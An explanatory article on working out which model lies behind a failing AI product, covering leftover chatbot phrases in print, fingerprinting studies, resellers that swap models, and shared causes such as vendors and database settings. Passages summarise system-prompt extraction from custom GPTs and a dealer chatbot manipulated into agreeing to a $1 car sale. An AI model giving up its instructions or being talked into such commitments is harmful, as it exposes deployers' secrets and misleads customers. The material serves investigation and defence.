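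One of these phrases can help identify the model's version as well as its maker. A model's training data stops at a certain date, and ChatGPT used to mention that date when a question called for newer information. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* found 115 results for "As of my last knowledge update" and reported that the months and years in the papers matched the dates of earlier ChatGPT updates. However, several versions may share a date, and models sometimes get their own wrong.

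### Traces of a website

Some of the leftover text in research papers came from ChatGPT's website rather than from the model. The site used to show a button labelled "Regenerate response" under each answer, and careless authors copied the label along with the text. Science in Poland reports more than a hundred such cases.

The "Regenerate response" label is part of the ChatGPT website, so it identifies the product rather than the model. In 2023, subscribers could switch between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any change in the label, so two papers that both contain it may include text from different models. A shop's chatbot that uses one of those models through the API would never show the label, because the API returns only the answer.

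Tags on links can provide similar evidence. ChatGPT's website may add a short tag to a link that shows the linked site where the visitor came from. If a report contains a link with that tag, somebody probably copied the link from ChatGPT, but the surrounding text may be their own or another model's.

Unlike the model's own phrases, a button label in a published text is good evidence that someone copied the text from the website by hand. If one of the Amazon listings had contained "Regenerate response", there would be little doubt that the seller had done this. The absence of a label proves nothing, since most people who copy an answer leave the label out.

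The distinction is less clear for phrases in the answer itself, because a chat website's system prompt can affect how answers begin and end. The academic authors may all have used the same website, and so shared its system prompt as well as its model. To show that the model alone produces a phrase, an investigator needs to get it through the API with no system prompt.

### What newspapers leave in now

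By 2025, a different kind of leftover was appearing in print. On 12 November that year the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published a report on car sales that ended with an offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version", as Mothership (2025) reported. In The Tribune's *Digital age embarrassment for Pakistan as newspaper prints ChatGPT note!*, Dawn is reported to have apologised and accepted that it had broken its own policy on AI. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, has collected more recent cases, and four of them involve text of this kind:

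| Date | Publication | What it left in |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Space Daily | An opening line announcing that the sources were ready and the writing could begin |
| May 2026 | The Telegraph | An introduction to "two additional subheads", halfway through an article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |
| July 2026 | Marie Claire Australia | A comment that the new wording "feels a little tighter and more magazine-style" |
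| July 2026 | Bristol Live (on Facebook) | An offer to write other headlines or shorten the story |

The older phrases mostly appeared when the model had not done or could not do what it was asked, while the newer ones come from answers in which it did the task and then talked about it. One likely reason is that models can now do more. A model that can search the web has less need to mention its last update or apologise for being unable to read a tweet. The Space Daily line looks like it came from an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps and comments on its progress.

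A publisher whose filter looks for "I cannot fulfill this request" would have missed all five of the newspaper cases. The newer phrases also give investigators less help in identifying the model. The Amazon titles named OpenAI, but an offer to write a snappier version could come from almost any recent chatbot. Tobitt describes the Bristol Live text as an apparent response from ChatGPT, and the Telegraph declined to comment.

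The newer leftovers also contain more details specific to the user. The Space Daily line included a promise of "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks", a requirement that presumably came from the publisher's instructions, in which case the publisher also leaked part of its prompt. According to the Bristol Live text, the chatbot had no specific instructions and so followed "our previous tasks", which means it either had access to earlier requests or invented them. Neither detail would help match these texts with those of another company that uses the same model.

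### The model's words and the missing check

In all these cases the model wrote the words and nobody removed them before publication. A different model might have worded its refusal differently, but a script with no check would have published that too. Yang and Menczer expected bot operators to start checking with simple keyword filters, which cost almost nothing.

The people who published these phrases used the same model, but they were also careless. Many others must have received the same refusals from that model, then deleted them and tried again. Marie Claire Australia's publisher said its reporter had followed company policy by using AI to refine the wording, so on that account the only mistake was leaving the comment in.

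A search for a stock phrase finds only the text of people who failed to remove it, so the 1,362 articles Strzelecki found are a minimum for undeclared use of ChatGPT, and the true number could be many times higher. Such searches are also a poor way to compare models, because a model with a long, distinctive refusal will leave more searchable traces than one that answers "Sorry, I can't help with that", even if both refuse equally often.

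Other models may also have picked up the phrase "as an AI language model", because developers train new models on text from the web. Amazon sellers, academic authors and the 76 people in Yang and Menczer's sample who were probably quoting ChatGPT all helped to spread its refusals there. A model trained on that text may even learn the reference to OpenAI's policy, and some models do name the wrong company as their maker. The phrase was fairly clear evidence of an OpenAI model in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious competitors, but in a product launched in 2026 it could have come from another company's model.

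## Finding out which model a product runs on

A leftover phrase may suggest who trained a model, but to blame a particular model for a failure, an investigator has to show that the product was using it at the time. From strongest to weakest, the evidence can include request logs, contracts and lists of data processors, model names in network traffic, public statements, fingerprinting (identifying a model from its answers to chosen questions), and the product's answer when asked what it is.

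### Logs and contracts

When a deployer's software calls a model, the developer's servers normally record the time, the customer's account, the model version used and an ID for the request. If the deployer's log has the same ID next to the bad answer, that version almost certainly produced it. Outsiders cannot see either log without the companies' cooperation or a court order. Companies also tend to delete logs after a set period, so an investigator should ask for them early.

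The deployer's log is weaker evidence on its own. It shows which model the software requested, but if the deployer gets access through a reseller, the reseller may have sent the request to a different model. The log may also contain only a general name that always points to the developer's latest version.

A contract shows which developer a deployer pays, though usually only the parties, their auditors and regulators can read it. Many companies also publish a list of the outside firms that process their users' data. But a company that lists OpenAI may use OpenAI's models only to summarise support calls, while the chatbot runs on something else. The list may also omit the developer. GOV.UK Chat used Claude through Amazon's cloud, so a list for a product like that might name only Amazon.

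### The model name in Cursor's traffic

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn sent the tool's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays each message before passing it on, and found the model's ID in an outgoing request.

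Both companies soon confirmed the connection. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president who said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot added, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised partnership.

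The ID would have been less conclusive without these confirmations, because whoever runs the server can attach any model to it. The method also fails for most chatbots, because they call the model from the deployer's server, where users cannot intercept the request.

Even when the facts are known, it is hard to say which model Cursor "runs on". A failure in Composer 2 might come from Kimi, and then other products built on Kimi could share it. If it comes from Cursor's own training, they probably would not. The share of computing power used in each stage of training doesn't show which is the source, since a small amount of extra training can change which cases a model fails on. The answer also goes out of date quickly. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which uses the same version of Kimi, but Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the computing power used to train it, according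 to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch.

Public statements are easy to find but can mislead by omission, as Cursor's launch announcement did. Deployers may also name a model in a press release and replace it months later without issuing another release, and some toymakers' claims about the models in their toys are doubtful. A statement is more convincing when the deployer and the developer give the same account, as Cursor and Moonshot did.

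### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

The easiest test, asking the product what it is, is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a small subset of models, mostly open ones, could give their name or origin, and only one of the models tested gave its exact version. The paper lists 14 models that answered wrongly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's laboratory DeepMind, and SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3.

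A model cannot look up its own identity. It produces a likely answer based on its training, so a model trained on text from ChatGPT may call itself ChatGPT. The deployer can also put a true or false name in the system prompt, and the model will usually repeat it, so even a correct answer may be only the deployer's claim. This describes models from 2024. Newer ones may identify themselves more accurately, but a system prompt can still override what they learned.

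### How fingerprinting works

Wrong answers about identity can still help an investigator, because different models make different mistakes. Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, while its larger relative Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi. Pasquini and colleagues' method, LLMmap, uses such differences in four steps:

1. Choose questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt. The researchers started with about 50 and kept the eight that worked best together. Useful kinds include "Who created you?", harmful requests (because models word their refusals differently) and sentences that mix languages.
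2. Collect answers from known models. LLMmap's collection covers 42 versions, each with 75 combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and, in some cases, retrieved documents.
3. Turn the answers into features. Software converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network combines the lists.
4. Put the same questions to the unknown product and find the known model whose features are closest.

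LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. The tests used system prompts that had not appeared in training. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which it tended to confuse with a version that another company had trained further.

Accuracy fell to 81% for models that the researchers added to the collection without retraining the network. A separate check for models missing from the collection was right about 82% of the time. Accuracy fell by more than half when a filter replaced the product's answers to two kinds of question, those about its identity and those that triggered refusals. It recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of question.

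### Questions that suit the product

A pharmacy's chatbot will probably block a question about bombs, and perhaps one about who created it. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested the eight questions LLMmap uses to identify a model against 18 system prompts, with a filter for off-topic questions. The filter blocked 133 of the 144 combinations. The paper's own method writes new questions about the product's subject, and the same filter blocked only 3 of 54.

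AdaptPrint then compares the product with candidate models in three ways. It sends the candidates the same question. It gives them the first part of the product's answer and compares their continuations with the rest of the original. Finally, it sends the product and the candidates a follow-up question about that answer. This should work because a model given its own earlier words is likely to continue much as it did before, even without the hidden system prompt.

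Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models under the 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top five 92.1% of the time. With only one, it ranked the right model first 56% to 66% of the time.

LLMmap ranked the right model first only 36.6% of the time in this test, down from 95.3%, but the models were newer and its reference answers came from a single general system prompt. When Li and colleagues added reference answers from the other system prompts and cut the candidates to 12, LLMmap reached 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. A fingerprinting tool is therefore likely to do worse on a real product than in its developers' own tests.

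Some candidate will always score highest, even if the product's real model isn't on the list. Li and colleagues therefore accept a result only if the top candidate leads the second by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more models that aren't on the list, but also more correct answers. Further training by the deployer also makes the base model harder to identify. AdaptPrint ranked the right base model first in 8 of 12 trials on two lightly retrained versions of a Llama model. Cursor's training of Composer 2 was much heavier than the retraining in those trials.

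### Testing one suspect

Often the investigator already suspects a particular model and only needs to confirm it or rule it out. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. On these facts, the model keeps giving the same answer, while other models often give a different one. Common facts are less useful because most models know them, and very obscure ones are less useful because a model's guess changes each time. The model's answer can be wrong, such as an incorrect date, as long as the model repeats it consistently.

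The tester asks the genuine model, through its official API, to propose questions about obscure facts with numerical answers. The tester repeats the questions under different settings, keeps those with stable answers, and measures how often the model's answers still vary. The tester then asks the suspect service the same questions and checks whether its answers differ from the stored ones more often than the genuine model's do. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with 681 questions, the genuine model's answers differed on 4.3% of them. One reseller's "Opus" also differed on 4.3%, while another's differed on 47.9%.

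KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the false model was cheaper than the genuine one or in the same price band. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models, or in 28 more in September 2026, though with only 44 tests the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. System prompts had little effect on KBF. In six setups with different instructions and randomness settings, two of which also included retrieved documents, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 tests of genuine models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of those 30.

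Fang and colleagues designed KBF for services that resell API access, and it may work less well on finished products. A pharmacy chatbot's filter could block most questions about obscure numbers and leave too few answers to score. KBF also cannot name an unknown model. If the product's answers do not match those of the suspected model, the investigator has to choose another model and start again.

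### When a 95% accurate test misleads

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 products, of which 20 run on model A. The test names model A for 95% of the products that use it, and wrongly names it for 5% of those that don't:

- Products on model A: 20 × 0.95 = 19 correct results
- Other products: 980 × 0.05 = 49 false results

The test names model A for 68 products and is right about 19 of them, or 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates:

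P(model A, given that the test names it) = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

If 400 of the 1,000 products ran on model A, the test would correctly identify 380 of them and wrongly flag 30 of the other 600, so a positive result would be right 93% of the time. The investigator therefore needs a rough idea of how common the model is among similar products before interpreting a result.

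LLMmap's 95% differs slightly because its errors are divided among 41 wrong versions. If they were spread evenly, it would falsely identify any one version only about 0.12% of the time. Among the 980 products, that would produce about one false result, and a positive result would be right 94% of the time. But the confusion over Llama-3-70B shows that the errors are not spread evenly. If many of the products run on a close relative of model A, false results could again outnumber correct ones.

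A second test with the same error rates would raise the 28% to 88% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the same eight questions would add much less, because a system prompt that caused an error the first time would probably cause it again. A contract or a matching public statement would be more useful.

### Sellers who serve a different model

A deployer can be wrong about which model its own product runs on. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four services have since closed, and any logs they kept are presumably gone.

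The researchers tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, LLMmap matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. Four of the 11 resembled another developer's model. For example, the "GPT-5" offered by two services resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven resembled a different model or version from the same developer, and fingerprinting is more likely to confuse models that share a developer.

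In a trial with known models, the same check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 flags are probably right. (The trial covered only three kinds of substitution, so the error rates for others may differ.)

A service can also supply the right model and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning before it answers. If a medical app bought access from such a service, an investigator who put the failed questions to Google's API might get good answers and wrongly blame the app's instructions.

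Open models raise a similar problem, because any company can host them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared repeated answers to the same prompts from hosting companies and from the Llama models Meta had published, to test whether both sets could have come from the same model. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 hosted versions differed from Meta's. The test doesn't show the cause of a difference, which might be compression to save money, further training or a hidden watermark in the text.

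Honest hosts also change settings, and it is hard to allow for this without missing real substitutions. Fang and colleagues also ran the model equality test in their 30 trials on genuine models with varied instructions and settings, and it raised a false alarm in 29. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the test to tolerate such changes. This nearly eliminated the false alarms, but with 200 requests the adjusted test could no longer detect a seller who replaced 10% of the answers.

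API-TAIL's own method first adjusts for changes that affect all the answers, then counts individual answers that remain very unlikely for the named model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. It caught nothing in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The method also requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only for open models.

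### Products that use several models

A product may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. A fingerprint identifies the model that answered the test questions, which may not be the one that failed. An investigator can reduce this risk by asking test questions that match the failed conversation in subject, length and difficulty. Refusals need particular care, because a filter may have produced them instead of the model.

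KBF can detect mixed routing only if enough requests go to the second model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, 15% to 55% of requests had to go to the second model for KBF to detect the mixture 95% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Sellers may also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns for this reason.

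Silent replacement is harder to deal with after an incident, because a chatbot fingerprinted in June may not be running the model that gave bad advice in April. Saved answers from April may help, since two of AdaptPrint's three comparisons need only an old question and its answer. Those two alone ranked the right model first 73.6% of the time, but they used questions written for the purpose, and ordinary customer questions would probably work less well. The candidate models must also still be available.

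### What to record

An incident report should give the model, version, date, access route and confidence, with the evidence for each. An entry for an imaginary bank's chatbot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, which the bank did not train further |
| Version | Unknown; the bank's log gives only the general name |
| Date | Failure on 3 April; fingerprint test on 10 June |
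| Access route | The bank's website, which reached the model through a reseller's standard price tier |
| Confidence | Moderate; the log and the fingerprint agree, but the developer has not confirmed the request |

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the exact web address of the API and the price tier, and keeping the raw answers with their response times. Fang and colleagues found that the price tier mattered when they tested seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version at five of the resellers and the more expensive version at one.

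If the evidence does not establish the version, the entry should read "unknown". Someone comparing incidents later could mistake a guess for a confirmed version and wrongly count two products as sharing a model.

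## Checking what else the products share

Deployers who rent the same model often buy from the same vendor, copy the same example code or leave the same setting alone. Any of these shared integration patterns can produce matching failures that look like a defect in the model. An investigator can check for seven of them:

| What the products may share | Trace it leaves | Comparison that would expose it |
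|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vendor | The same chat window or "powered by" label on several websites; a fix that reaches all of them at once | The vendor's products on another model, and another vendor's products on this model |
| Framework or tutorial code | Identical error messages or odd formatting; failures that begin with one release of the framework | The same questions to the same model without the framework |
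| Copied system prompt | The same unusual rules or sentences in products from different makers | The copied prompt on another model, and this model with a newly written prompt |
| Default setting | Failures that begin when a supplier changes the default and spare customers who chose their own value | The same product with only that setting changed |
| Retrieval source | The same link, passage or outdated figure in the wrong answers | The same question with search turned off or with a corrected document |
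| Developer's servers | Failures that start and stop on the same dates for many deployers; notices on status pages | The same model on the same day through another company's servers |
| Missing review step | Published mistakes that any reader would have caught | The drafts that a more careful deployer rejected |

The last comparison requires a deployer willing to share its rejected drafts. If those drafts contain the same mistakes, the model makes them whether or not the deployer is careful, and review keeps some of them from reaching the public.

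### One vendor behind many car dealers

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, got its chatbot to write computer code, recommend a Ford and agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The chat window was labeled "Powered by ChatGPT", so it was easy to suspect that OpenAI's model was at fault.

The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* traced the chatbot to Fullpath, a company that sells software to car dealers. Fullpath had launched a GPT-4 product for dealerships in April 2023 (Fullpath, 2023), and Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that it supplied chatbots to hundreds of them. General Motors told The Autopian that individual dealers had signed up for the tool themselves. Each dealer was therefore a separate deployer, but an investigator should count their chatbots as one integration because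 Fullpath supplied them all.

About a day after the story spread, The Autopian tried what looked like the same chatbot at another Chevrolet dealer and at a Ford dealer. Both refused any question unrelated to cars. In Horwitz (2023), *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive confirmed that the company had added new measures. One would expect a shared vendor's change to reach dealers of two brands this quickly, but nobody had tested those two chatbots beforehand, so they may never have had the fault.

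The quick fix does not rule out a flaw in the model, because new instructions can hide a weakness without removing it. But the coding answers were not a defect in the model, since OpenAI built it to write code, among other things, and nothing in the product had limited it to the subject of cars. The $1 Tahoe is harder to attribute, because a model that agrees too readily with customers might cause trouble for any vendor. To find out, an investigator would have needed to test another company's sales chatbot built on the same model.

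A shared vendor can also have evidence that no single dealer has. Gizmodo reported that Fullpath could review the logs of every request to the chatbot. Fullpath's Horwitz counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and wrote that 99% of them failed, which leaves about 30 successes. This is the vendor's own count, and it had reason to make the number of successes look small. Still, nobody could have calculated a failure rate from the screenshots on social media, because they showed almost only successes.

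### Leaked instructions

When a system prompt leaks, the leaked text came from the deployer. A model on its own doesn't know a shop's private discount rule. If the shop keeps the rule in its own software and never puts it in the prompt, no model can reveal it.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions and uploading files, and OpenAI's store of them offers a large set of cases. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, studied a sample of 14,904 and reported that about 92% would reveal their instructions to an outsider. (The abstract gives 92.2% and the body 92.9%.) The results by category include only 200 GPTs from each of two catch-all categories, so they add up to 4,318 leaking GPTs out of roughly 4,650. The rate therefore seems to rest on about a third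 of the sample, which is still a large number of GPTs.

The researchers also ran their tests on eight of OpenAI's models without a custom GPT's instructions. Each had at least one weakness, but none leaked. The paper lists four weaknesses that persist in the base models and that custom GPTs may inherit, and leakage is not among them.

That comparison is imperfect. ChatGPT has its own hidden instructions, so a model without a deployer's instructions may still have something to leak. The paper also reports only a yes or no for each model and attack, which cannot rule out an occasional leak.

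A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the custom GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested, 21 resisted all seven attacks and 114 failed all seven. The researchers asked each one which model it used. All 114 that failed named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, as did 10 of the resistant ones, while the other 11 refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the base model alone does not determine how well a custom GPT resists attack, and that the resistant ones probably had protective instructions. A model's account of its own identity is weak evidence, but custom GPTs on OpenAI's platform run only on OpenAI's models.

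The model contributes to a leak, since a model that never repeated its instructions would protect even a careless deployer. But the deployer's choice is decisive, because removing the secret from the prompt prevents the leak with any model, while switching to a model that repeats its instructions less often only makes a leak less likely.

The thousands of leaking GPTs were all built with OpenAI's own tool, so they are not independent cases. They can't show how often products with a different scaffold would leak on the same model.

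Leaks can also spread other failures. Ogundoyin and colleagues warn that people can use leaked instructions to clone a custom GPT, and the clone would copy any mistake in them. Suppose two travel assistants from different makers both say that children need no passport. If both system prompts contain this false rule, the investigator should run one of the prompts on another developer's model. If that model also says children need no passport, the prompt can produce the error without the shared model.

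The assistants might instead have read the same web page. Custom GPTs can search the web through Microsoft's Bing, so two with different instructions may receive the same outdated page about passports. The investigator should look for a shared link, then ask again with search turned off. If the false rule disappears, the page is the likely source. Otherwise, the model may have learned the rule in training, perhaps from the same page.

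### Changed defaults in a shared scaffold

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), its Cowork product and the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies can use to build agents. They did not affect the API.

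On March 4, Anthropic tried to shorten long waits by lowering the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code requested from the model. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about it. The company reversed the change on April 7. Before then, an investigator could have asked a user with the complaint to select the old setting and retry the same task.

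The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the model no longer had its reasons for earlier choices. Starting a new conversation for each question works for most tests, but it would not have revealed this bug. The investigator would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then return to it.

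The third was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in it. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Blaming the newer version would therefore have been a mistake.

Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because each change affected different users at different times. When other companies build products with a shared kit, it is therefore worth recording the kit's version as well as the model's. If several products start failing soon after the same kit update, the investigator can go back to the earlier version of the kit without changing the model.

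### Faults on the developer's servers

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has changed the model or the product. In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude reduced the quality of its answers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in that conversation tended to go there too, so some users could get a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

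The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers. It put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options, and the same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

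Many products that called Claude through Anthropic would have failed over the same dates, and switching to another developer's model would have fixed them. Anyone relying on the model test would then have concluded that Claude was at fault. But switching to another developer's model usually changes the servers too, so the test can't show whether the model or the servers caused the failures.

A better comparison is between the same model accessed through different providers. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own clouds. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon and less than 0.0004% through Google. The other two faults did not affect those routes. A deployer whose chatbot produced stray Thai characters on August 27 could have sent the same requests through Amazon, found no such characters and suspected Anthropic's servers.

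The comparison needs many requests when a fault is rare. At the early rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 separate conversations would have had only a 55% chance of including a misdirected request, and not every misdirected request gets a bad answer. Repeating the test after the repair also helps, if the same model version is still available. If the failure has disappeared but the model hasn't changed, the servers probably caused it.

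Status pages are a quick first check, but their early entries can be incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved faults, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, while the company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the notice. Its full account, on September 17, described a third fault and confirmed that Opus 4.1 had been affected in August. Anyone who had relied on the first notice to rule out a server fault in Opus 4.1 would have been wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the mix of symptoms "didn't point to any single cause".

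Deployers' status pages may name the supplier at fault. In June 2025, Bito's *Request duration regression for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4* listed Anthropic's API as the affected service when long requests were timing out. In March 2026, AssemblyAI's *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* attributed a rise in errors to Amazon's cloud, so access through Amazon can fail too. Deployers notice failed or timed-out requests at once, but poor answers are harder to spot and may never appear on a status page.

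### Apps that share a database setting

Some failures of AI products do not involve the model. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users, exposed their conversations by storing them in Firebase, a Google service for app makers, with rules that gave almost anyone access. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher called Harry said he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people.

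Users of Codeway's Chat & Ask AI could choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the database exposed their messages whichever they chose, so no single model was the cause. Harry then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same problem in 103 of them, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Other Codeway apps were among those exposed, and the company fixed all of its apps within hours.

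Harry's online register, Firehound, lists the affected apps. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports that 196 of 198 mostly AI-powered apps (99%) leaked data. But 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* describes the 198 as apps that Firehound had already identified as leaking, so the 99% does not measure how often such apps leak data. The OECD's monitor also classifies the leaks as a single AI incident, although its summary attributes them to poor security practices.

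Ordinary apps have this problem too, which shows how little it depends on AI. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh examined 1.5 million popular Android apps of every kind. About 800,000 had usable Firebase details, and 11,126 of those (1.4%) exposed users' records. This rate is far below Harry's 103 in 200, but the difference doesn't establish that AI apps are 37 times as likely to expose records. Many of the 800,000 apps used Firebase only to collect usage statistics and had no user records in it to expose, and the two researchers used different scans.

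Google told MrBruh that database access is private by default and that customers who open it do so on purpose. Its console warned customers who opened a database to everyone, but not those who opened it to any "authenticated" user, even if strangers could register themselves. App makers may well have thought the second setting was safe. The common factor would then be a confusing option and a missing warning, so an investigator should record the access rule as well as the name of the service.

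### When a model wrote the faulty setup

The model may still contribute to a database failure if it wrote the app. Lovable builds apps from plain-language descriptions. The security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that stored their data in Supabase, another database service, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. Some of that data, such as price lists, was presumably meant to be public, but in 7,403 projects it included email addresses.

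*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm UpGuard read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password and blamed apps built by AI coding agents. More than half of the databases contained personal data. The two sets of apps may overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added.

If a coding model often leaves out access rules, thousands of apps built with it will lack them, even if no model runs inside those apps. But the same gap could come from Lovable's templates, Supabase's settings or customers who never checked. An investigator could ask the coding model for the same app through its API, without Lovable, and inspect the database rules it writes. They could also have Lovable build the app with a different model. If the rules were still missing, that would suggest a cause other than the original model.

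The official record of an earlier flaw leaves open who was responsible. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, attributes the flaw to an inadequate database policy in Lovable up to April 2025. According to the entry, Lovable disputes this, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own app's data.

A missing review step may matter as much as the code. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Lovable and three similar tools, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, and employees often published apps without company oversight. To separate the effect of missing review from that of the code, an investigator could compare companies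 that use the same tool but differ in whether they review apps before publication.

### Counting integrations

To avoid treating one vendor's products as separate evidence, the investigator should count integrations:

1. Define the failure precisely.
2. List every component, other than the model, that could have produced it.
3. Put any two products that share such a component in the same group.
4. Count the groups.

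Suppose twelve pharmacy chatbots, all built on model A, recommend the same discontinued medicine:

| Products | What they share | Integrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | One vendor, which wrote their instructions | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | One public template with its system prompt unchanged | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | One outdated list of medicines that they search | 1 |

The twelve failing products fall into three groups, one for each integration. If product 4 also searched the outdated list, the first and third groups would merge, leaving two. The four steps don't count the model as a shared component because it is the suspected cause. All the products use the same model, so grouping by model would reduce any number of cases to one before the investigation began.

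Three failures are much weaker evidence than twelve. Suppose each integration has a 10% chance of this failure for reasons unrelated to the model. The chance that twelve named integrations would all fail is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. For three it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. That still looks like strong evidence, but only if the investigator picked the three before knowing that they failed. If the investigator found them by searching 30 integrations on model A, a 10% rate would produce three failures on average.

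Counting each group as one case is strict, because products in a group may not always fail together. Two dealers with the same vendor can still write some of their own instructions. For groups of equal size, survey statisticians use a formula that allows for this:

**effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of products, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between failures within a group. In the pharmacy example, n is 12 and m is 4. If products in a group always fail together, r is 1 and the formula gives 3. If r is 0.5, it gives 4.8, and if products fail independently, r is 0 and it gives 12. One shared failure is not enough to estimate r. The investigator would need to ask the products in each group many questions, and until then the strict count is safer.

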